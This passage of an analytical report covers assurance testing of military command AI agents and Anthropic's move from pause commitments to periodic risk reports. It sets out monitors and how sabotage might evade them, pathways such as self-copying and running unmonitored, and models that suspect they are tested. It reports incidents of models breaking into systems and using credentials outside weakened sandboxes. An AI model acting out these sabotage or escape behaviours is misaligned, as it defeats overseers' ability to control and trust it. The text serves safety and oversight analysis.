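| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without any declared change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
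| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification fixes |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | The agent works fast, changes over time and is hard to interpret |

The review covers only public documents, so it misses classified programmes and much of the practical skill that testers never write down. Richard and colleagues also interviewed a dozen experts, but chose them through personal contacts. More importantly, they did not test any agents. They infer the weaknesses from how agents and the methods work, and do not judge Agent Network or any other system. They also don't say how many of the 240 practices rely on each assumption, which would have shown where the problem is worst.

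Still, the reasoning is persuasive in the worked cases. One case, on bounded behaviour, involves an agent that tracks the state of every unit in a theatre of war and recommends where to send each one. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the main force unscreened when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts cases by type would put both proposals in the class "reassign one unit" and might test only the first.

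Testers could add a class for moves that expose a force about to attack, and one for each of the many other dangers a good team would think of. But the harm depends on timing and on what every other unit is doing, so testers cannot identify the dangerous combinations from their list of units and data feeds.

### Evidence that ages without a declared change

In the other case, an agent serving a group of warships combines radar, sonar and allied reports into one picture of the surrounding sea, and maintains that picture when the watch officer changes. It passes on its inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. Suppose it detects a slow radar contact, guesses that the contact is a fishing boat, and stores "fishing boat". The next officer treats this as a fact, and so does the agent when it decides which contacts to check again.

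Memory that did not exist during testing now affects the agent's behaviour. Nobody has changed the software or the model, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid but would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how short tests can miss mistakes that build up in an agent's memory. Suppose each four-hour watch has a 1% chance of permanently leaving a mistaken inference there. A one-watch test that starts with an empty memory will end with a clean one 99% of the time. After 30 days at sea, or 180 watches, the chance that the memory is still clean is 0.99^180, or about 16%. Even a thousand one-watch tests would not show how the agent behaves with a month of accumulated mistakes.

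An agent may treat a stored note as a fact, a plan or an instruction, whereas ordinary software handles each record by a fixed rule. This is why a command agent may need retesting as its memory grows, even though nobody retests ordinary software every month because its database has filled up with errors. Richard and colleagues have no measurements of how much a month of memory changes a command agent. The owner of the headquarters agent could give old runs a quarter of their weight because the developer had announced the retraining. Memory builds up without an announcement, so the weight of old runs would have to fall with time or with the amount stored.

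### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think nobody can currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in command". They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case could make instead.

| Group | Claim | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | The command trusts the agent only for a stated role and setting | Works for driverless cars, but a battlefield is harder to specify and has an enemy in it |
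| | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Automated judges are unreliable |
| | Software checks high-consequence actions against precise rules before they take effect | Tools exist for narrow rules, not for whole missions |
| Keeping track of change | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from run-to-run variation | Repeated runs give a baseline, and monitors are promising |
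| | They can trace the change and judge whether it is sensible adaptation or drift | Logs show which memories the agent used, but not which one caused the change |
| | A correction reaches every copy of a mistaken belief in time | Current agents often fail at this |
| Combining agents | Testers have measured how a team of agents departs from tests of its members | Attacks on whole teams are an immature form of testing with no common protocol |
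| | They can observe and test the messages between agents | Early experiments |
| | They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planting known faults is an old technique, but the proposed safeguards are untested |
| | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | No validated thresholds |

Two of these methods look at least partly usable now. Repeated runs show how much an agent's behavior varies, though they take time. Software-enforced rules can block particular actions, such as any reassignment that leaves an attacking force unscreened, without requiring testers to list everything else the agent might do. Many of the other methods come from recent preprints, and those borrowed from other fields are untested in military command.

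A language model can serve as an automated judge that reads thousands of an agent's records and marks the bad ones. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with human experts, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use these judges to choose which records people should read, but not to certify an agent.

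The claims about teams of agents have the weakest support. In one cited experiment, an attacker combined two models that had each given unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, and the combination gave unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a military staff of agents working together, but it shows why results for single agents may not apply to teams. Testing the whole team is also difficult. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs, so it takes many runs to tell whether a design helps or harms.

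The table contains no claims about supervisability. Assessing it requires experiments on people, which the reviewed practices don't include, and a stable record of how the agent performs. The department's promise that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision" therefore remains untested. Stanley says that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one target every four minutes. Many people were working at once, so each target may have received much more than four minutes' attention, but an approval rate near 100% wouldn't show whether the officers were checking carefully or not at all. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. In exercises, testers could also plant bad recommendations and count how many the operators catch.

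### Expiry conditions and owners

Some evidence can be gathered only once an agent is in service. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and give it a sample of the inputs the fielded agent receives. In an invented example, two copies with the same memory disagree on 8 of 200 inputs because of ordinary variation. If the fielded agent disagrees with the frozen copy on 24 of 200 a month later, chance probably doesn't explain the increase. The fielded agent may still be right, because it may know more about the situation. Someone therefore has to read the 24 cases to judge which answers are better.

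Richard and colleagues want anything testers cannot show to have defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. They cite aviation and nuclear power as models for reopening approval when behaviour changes. They also cite plans that American medical regulators accept in advance for a limited range of updates. The register entry for the naval agent might read as follows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
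| Not yet shown | How the agent behaves with more than 30 days of memory |
| Evidence expires | After 30 days, when the model or a data source changes, or when the agent disagrees with its frozen copy on more than 10% of inputs |
| Owner | The commander of the task group |
| Action on expiry | Clear all inferences from memory, keep the observations, and test again |

The action in the last row depends on whether the agent labelled its inferences when it stored them. According to Richard and colleagues, developers rarely record where each item in memory came from. The 10% limit is invented, and nobody yet knows how to set it. Richard and colleagues say the main open problem is deciding how large a change in behaviour should lead to new tests, a return to an earlier version, or withdrawal. Without such a limit, an owner is accountable for a risk but has no agreed point at which to act.

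### What existing logs show about a proposed change

Owners also change agents on purpose, and then need to know how much of the old evidence still applies. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates part of the answer from logs the owner already has.

In the main example, a second model scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, and a gate uses the score to allow or block the action. "Gate" here means a filter that runs during operation, not a condition for release. The old gate let everything through. The owner is considering a stricter one, so software replays each logged episode up to the first step where the new gate would have acted differently.

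If the old and new gates would make the same decisions throughout an episode, the logged outcome still applies. If the new gate would have ended the episode, harm before that point still counts, harm after it does not, and the owner declares how much loss the interruption would cause. A retry gate is harder to assess because it refuses the action and lets the agent try something else, and the old system's logs contain no such refusals.

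The overall harm rate under a retry gate is therefore

harm rate = *q* + *m* × *p*

where *q* is the share of episodes in which the log already establishes harm, *m* is the share that the log leaves open, and *p* is the harm rate among those open episodes. The log gives *q* and *m*, but *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the harm rate could be anywhere from *q* to *q* + *m*. Collecting more logs of the same kind makes *q* and *m* more precise but does nothing to narrow *p*.

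Missing details in a log can also leave a range of possible harm rates. Suppose the monitor gives four actions the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate ends any episode with a score above 0.94. The episode would end at the third action, so the gate would prevent harm done by the fourth action but not by the second. A log that records only that harm occurred doesn't show which action caused it. On 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% when they knew the timing of each harm, but at most 15.9% when they didn't. An owner who wants to use logs this way has to decide what to record before knowing which change will come up.

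### The retry-gate experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an agent that ran commands in a bash sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They defined harm as running a command that broke a stated policy. They logged 7,200 episodes with no blocking and saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action. To predict how two proposed retry gates would perform, they restored the saved states and ran only the part of each episode that followed a refusal. They then ran both gates live to check the predictions.

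| | Retry gate 1 | Retry gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate from the log and the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Decision with the reruns, and in live runs | Refuse | Approve |

Under the approval rule, which they had set in advance, a gate had to keep harm at or below 25% and task success at or above 37%, each with 95% confidence. They had also fixed their predictions before looking at the live results, and required them to fall within 1.5 percentage points of the live harm rate. The predictions for both gates did, even allowing for sampling error. The simpler method of treating every refusal as the end of the episode gave a harm rate of 24.45% for gate 1. Taken at face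 value, that estimate would have led them to approve a gate that live runs showed to be too dangerous.

The reruns used 15% as many agent calls as the full live tests, and half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that smaller test afterwards. Neither comparison includes the work of producing the log, so the saving applies to an owner who has the log anyway.

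The 0.015 margin is reasonable for harm rates of 16% and 29%, but a command that tolerated only one serious error in 1,000 recommendations could not use a prediction that might be off by 15 in 1,000. Live harm was also slightly higher than predicted in all four comparisons of this kind, including one in an airline-booking environment, so an owner close to a limit should probably add an allowance for the difference.

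Restoring an agent's earlier surroundings is also much easier in a sandbox than at sea. Zhao and colleagues checked that the files were the same as before, but a naval agent's surroundings include other ships, allied reports and an enemy. Testers can replay recorded radar, but if the changed agent asks a submarine for a sonar reading that the old one never requested, the recording won't contain it. Zhao and colleagues' method at least exposes the problem, because such an episode stays open and widens the range.

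Two smaller experiments bear on the eight assumptions. In one, a second agent continued work in a space that another agent had already altered. The harm rate in the actual relay was 11.5%. Testing the second agent from a clean start predicted 17.8%, while starting it from the saved handover gave about 11.8%. The clean start overstated the danger here, but an empty memory could easily understate it for the naval agent with its mistaken fishing boats. In the other experiment, telling the agent about a gate made it abandon tasks more often than the logs predicted. This problem is related to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

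The most important result for Agent Network concerns new models. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the new one repeated none of the 99 logged episodes, so the replay was inconclusive and they would have needed to start again with new runs. All their agents came from one family of fairly small open models, and a closely related successor might repeat more episodes. But a department that replaces its models within 30 days of a new release should expect to lose much of its evidence each time.

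### Who could withdraw an agent

Richard and colleagues conclude that the determination to field an agent becomes "a continuing act". Because an agent's memory and model can change, it is hard to dispute that the evidence needs continuing review, but it is more doubtful that officials keep making the decision. Most systems stay in use until somebody objects, and an official who never objects has not decided anything. Expiry conditions can reverse this default, provided that the agent loses its permission and stops running unless a named person renews it.

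Dependence on an agent also raises the failure rate its owner can justify. In the earlier value-of-information example, withholding a function meant a loss of 2 units, and the owner did better to use it as long as it failed less than 2% of the time. Suppose the command has since given up its other ways of doing the work, so that withholding the function now means a loss of 20 units. The same calculation then favours using it as long as it fails less than 20% of the time, ten times the earlier limit, even though the agent is no safer.

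Maven gives some idea of how quickly commanders can come to depend on a system. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Stanley testified that the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. Agents built into Maven will be part of a system that commanders would find very hard to do without.

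Several parties could in principle withdraw such an agent, but each has a reason not to or lacks the means. The commander who uses it can ignore its advice, but would have to do so in the middle of a campaign. CDAO runs the project and could presumably switch the agents off everywhere. However, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that CDAO must report each month on how fast it deploys its projects. Officials who grant an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system, could revoke it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth wants the department's organisations to accept each other's permissions quickly. Approvals would then spread faster, but unless revocations did too, one command could keep using an agent that another had judged unsafe.

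The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of all of them, but it has fewer staff than it did. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of programmes on a faster route for fielding weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list included just 15 of these programmes by February 2026. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, but they probably have no formal say over Agent Network, because the department describes it as offering options and leaving commanders to choose the target.

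That leaves the secretary, who has the power to suspend an agent but also wrote the strategy. It would be better to give that authority to one official outside both CDAO and the commands, and to set the conditions for suspension before anyone depends on the agent. The official could turn off only the targeting options and let the agent keep searching reports, or return to the last model that testers had examined. Commands could also run regular exercises without the agent, so that staff keep their skills and everyone knows how much slower the work becomes. A command that has never tried this will tend to assume the worst about working without the agent, and will renew its permission regardless of the evidence.

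## Anthropic's move from capability thresholds to periodic risk reports

In September 2023, before many people depended on its work, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to pause that work if its safeguards weren't ready. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that called for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It now reports every few months on the overall risk from its models, which is closer to keeping a risk register than to setting conditions for stopping work.

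### Thresholds backed by a pause

Anthropic calls its 2023 thresholds if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, then the company would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic numbered each set of safeguards as an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

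After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also left basic techniques out of some tests, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. This can matter a great deal because an attacker can also try several times. A model that solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

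Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped a fixed safety margin between the current model and the threshold. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had missed its own limits and was itself the judge of whether to loosen them.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
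| 1.0 | September 2023 | Thresholds, required safeguards and the pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written case that the model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automating AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk reports and a public roadmap; no unconditional pause |
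| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; the company stays free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons; new rules for updates between reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised again; reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier |

Version 2.2 made a safeguard easier to meet just as it fell due, in the month when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. The company argued that the threat from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users with unguarded access, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, but an outsider should check this kind of change.

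### When the tests stopped giving an answer

By early 2026, Anthropic could no longer convincingly test whether a model had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

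Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, sets out the evidence. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they were no longer informative. In one test, it made a piece of low-level software run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold speedup that represented 40 hours of expert work. The decision was therefore based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

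Even if those 16 were a random sample of the staff, up to 16% of their colleagues could have disagreed (the 95% upper bound, from a uniform prior). A more serious problem is that the survey measured opinion, and the same employees' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help a novice produce a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, which leaves the results partly out of date.

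Anthropic was unsure whether the AI R&D-4 threshold had been crossed, so it applied some safeguards without deciding whether it had to. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had already promised such reports on sabotage for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Applying safeguards early is sensible when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic also chose which ones to apply.

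### What the new policy requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The capability thresholds remain mostly in the industry recommendations. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that it has contained the danger, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if others don't.

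Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but need not meet. Early goals included research into unusually strong security and central records of all important AI development. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals and replaced one of those two with more detailed goals.

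A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk from its models. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. For each threat, the report describes how the harm could occur, what tests showed, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Each report also covers safeguards that changed since the last one, models the company began using internally, and roadmap goals it missed.

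The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for an update between reports after some events, including the public release of a significantly more capable model and a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic has 30 days from such a finding to publish an analysis, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. Without such an event, a reader could be relying on a description seven months old, since reports can be six months apart and can describe the situation a month before publication.

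### Absolute and marginal risk

The reports distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk. In the February report, absolute risk is the level of risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The marginal risk from one company's model can be far lower than the total risk to the public. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that somebody uses an AI model in a terrible attack, and any of five companies' models would serve. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company could truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero even though the public faces a 10% risk.

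Anthropic must therefore report high absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the absolute risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and say what it has done to warn the public. The approval process also changes.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate and work may continue | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
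| The same, when marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve |
| Whether the public report leaves out too much to judge | The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that it does |
| Who reviews a report from outside | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |

The trust is a separate body that elects most of the board. The trust and the board ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. The chief executive, who has the strongest commercial reasons to continue, is one of the two people who judge whether the assessment is good enough.

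Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusion. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and have 30 days to comment publicly, but the company can complete its own approval before the comments arrive.

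The first condition depends on the ability that Anthropic found hard to test, and its definition keeps changing. In February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

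The July version also addresses the case where human researchers alone would now achieve only a fourfold gain a year, but AI keeps the total at ninefold. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold by the second route, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. The distinction is reasonable, but AI would by then be doing a large share of AI research, and outside review would still be optional.

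### One risk through successive reports

Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by falsifying the results of safety research. Anthropic has rated this risk repeatedly since its trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It later renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

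| Date | Models | Rating | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Trial report, with an internal review and one by METR |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Better monitors; a weaker case from capability tests |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security |
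| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low | The summary first said "low" by mistake |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low | More uncertainty after incidents during testing |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low | Better behaviour in one test, more suspicion of being tested |

Anthropic (2025) gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the redacted passages of the trial report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. The report came out on 28 October but mainly covered evidence up to 20 August, so its evidence was about ten weeks out of date.

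In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be pursuing dangerous goals. Its training gave it little reason to acquire them, and a similar earlier model had shown no warning signs in wide use. Anthropic also found no warning signs when it tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios and examined the model's internal workings. Finally, Anthropic thought the model was too unreliable at subtle, complicated tasks to hide such goals from this much scrutiny.

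The Anthropic report describes limits to this evidence. The argument from earlier models works only if the new model is trained similarly and is not dramatically more capable, so Anthropic warns against using it for every future model. A business simulation not designed as an alignment test also revealed mildly worrying behaviour that the main assessment would not have predicted. In another test, models were told to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models.

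Anthropic then examined eight pathways through which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. For each one, it graded how much the model's lack of any inclination to sabotage and the monitoring of the model reduced the risk.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor safety research on purpose | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
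| Sabotaging a few key experiments | Few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models | Few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | A moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
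| Sabotaging research at other developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Misleading a government | Many moderately complex acts | Strong | Weak |

This table is useful in a risk register because it shows where the case for safety is weakest. The risk of a model running unmonitored inside Anthropic has the least protection, since the summary lists no strong factor against it, rates monitoring as weak, and includes nothing else to compensate. An owner choosing the next test or safeguard would probably start there. However, the table gives no rates or upper bounds, so a reader can't tell how much weaker "weak" is than "moderate".

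The gradings for frequent and rare sabotage depend on the chance of detection. Automatic monitors checked at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Anthropic's coding agent. If a monitor recognised half of the sabotage it saw (an invented figure), each act would have a 5% chance of detection, so a model that needed only one act would escape detection 95% of the time. A model that committed 59 separate acts would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. People also read the code before it goes into shared systems, which makes detection more likely.

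But a disguise that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time, and then the model is hardly more likely to be caught over 59 acts than over one. Anthropic had tested parts of its monitoring but not the system end to end, and the monitors did not cover every internal use.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Two months later, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought the errors were harmless for a model with this level of capability, but that they suggested its standards would not be good enough for more capable models.

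The rating's last change of wording came in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the structure of that month's 186-page report. Anthropic divided the risk along the eight pathways into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knew about, unknown kinds that would affect the model in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in rare ones. For each kind,

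expected harm = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic graded these factors in words. The figures below are invented, with one catastrophe counting as 1. The last column shows what might follow if models could act covertly, that is, undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

| Kind of misalignment | If models cannot act covertly | If they can |
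|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Unknown, in many situations | 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Unknown, in rare situations | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0006 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075 |
| **Total** | **0.0012** | **0.0256** |

The factors are not independent, because most of them rest on the claim that models lack strong covert abilities. If there is a 5% chance that this claim is wrong, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.0012 + 0.05 × 0.0256, or about 0.0024, which is double the 0.0012 expected if the claim is true. Salako and Zhao found that an assessor's slight doubt about whether tests were independent had a similar effect.

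Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but Anthropic chose a rating of "low" because it was less sure of them.

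Raising the rating was prudent, but one word now had to express both the estimate and the doubt about it. A reader who saw only "low" might have concluded that the models had got worse. A register with separate fields would have shown a similar central estimate and a higher upper bound, so the owner would have known to look for better evidence about covert abilities and monitoring. Words are also easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic had to correct the summary of its Mythos 5 report from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

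Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1, again citing the incidents, and for Mythos 5.2 in November, despite a large improvement on one measure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

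### What reviewers disputed

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the August report claim by claim. Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating because there was so much uncertainty, but disagreed with several of the arguments for it.

One dispute is over whether monitoring would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic reasons that such a model would have to try repeatedly, that monitors could see some of the attempts, and that one detection would lead to a remedy. Mowshowitz replies that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after events at another company. Anthropic may monitor everyday internal use better than it monitored these test runs, but they still provide evidence about how quickly it notices a problem, which its argument otherwise lacks.

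Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are enough. A developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown only that it can handle those eight. The eight would be a fair sample of all dangers only if someone else had chosen them after the safeguards were in place. The August report also leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised a similar objection, with examples of enormous losses that required no deception.

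The LessWrong post calls the arguments about unlisted pathways and deliberate tampering unsatisfying, and points out that Anthropic often treats a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that there is none. That inference is valid if misalignment would probably have produced visible evidence, so it also depends on the claim about covert abilities. Anthropic included a review by Claude, which raised the same concern that a company tends to improve whatever it knows it will measure. Such a review can contain good objections, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic made Claude.

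The trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but didn't. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The case for doing so is fairly strong, since the August report was the first to raise the rating and much of the evidence was internal.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than its policy required, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto publication. This arrangement should prevent the kind of failure seen in the Nimrod case, where QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved work it hadn't read. METR has less power than a bank regulator, though, because it can publish an objection but can't order Anthropic to stop. METR's test results for Mythos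 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that automated research posed a low risk.

### The argument over the pause

Anthropic says it ended the pause commitment because of a collective-action problem. Under the old policy, it would have kept the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. It argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the strongest models. It also doubts that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

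Whether a pause reduces risk depends on how other developers respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and everyone else's add 3. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 points to 3. But if its customers and researchers move to careless rivals and raise the others' contribution to 5, the pause has increased the total risk. Anthropic says that such a situation has not yet arisen, so its argument rests on a forecast about competitors.

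A commitment to pause can also bias how test results are interpreted. When crossing a threshold has serious consequences for the company, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that the model falls just short. Anthropic concedes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, which would have kept the promise in name only. A risk report removes some of this pressure. The company could raise its rating in August with few consequences, because the policy attached no required action to the word "low".

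An estimate that triggers no action is easier to report honestly, but critics dislike that it can't stop anybody. In his other post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. In the later post, he accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when the rule is about to apply. Without that higher bar, a commitment would bind the company only when it was easy to keep.

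Defenders answer that the old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. This is a fair point about the wording, but a public promise can restrain a company that is free to withdraw it, because withdrawing it is embarrassing and gives employees and journalists something definite to object to. A promise to publish an assessment gives them less to hold the company to.

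Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Identifying either case requires reliable knowledge of what rival companies are doing in private, so a company that wanted to go ahead could usually find enough doubt to do so.

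Withholding a model from the public is another partial restraint. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic would keep its strongest model of the time internal, without slowing development broadly. This removes most of the danger of misuse by customers but much less of the danger of sabotage, because Anthropic expects a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from use inside the company.

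On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller experiments continued. The decision shows that a company can pause without a threshold that forces it to. It gives much less assurance that Anthropic would pause again, because the same people will decide and the company may have more to lose by stopping.

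The delay also gives some support to the collective-action argument. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that a six-week delay at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If that is roughly right, the delay is mainly valuable for whatever Anthropic fixes in the meantime and any example it sets for others.

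### What the law now adds

Governments have begun to require policies similar to Anthropic's early ones, and Anthropic counts this as a success of those policies. Two sets of rules directly affect how often a developer must reassess its risks.

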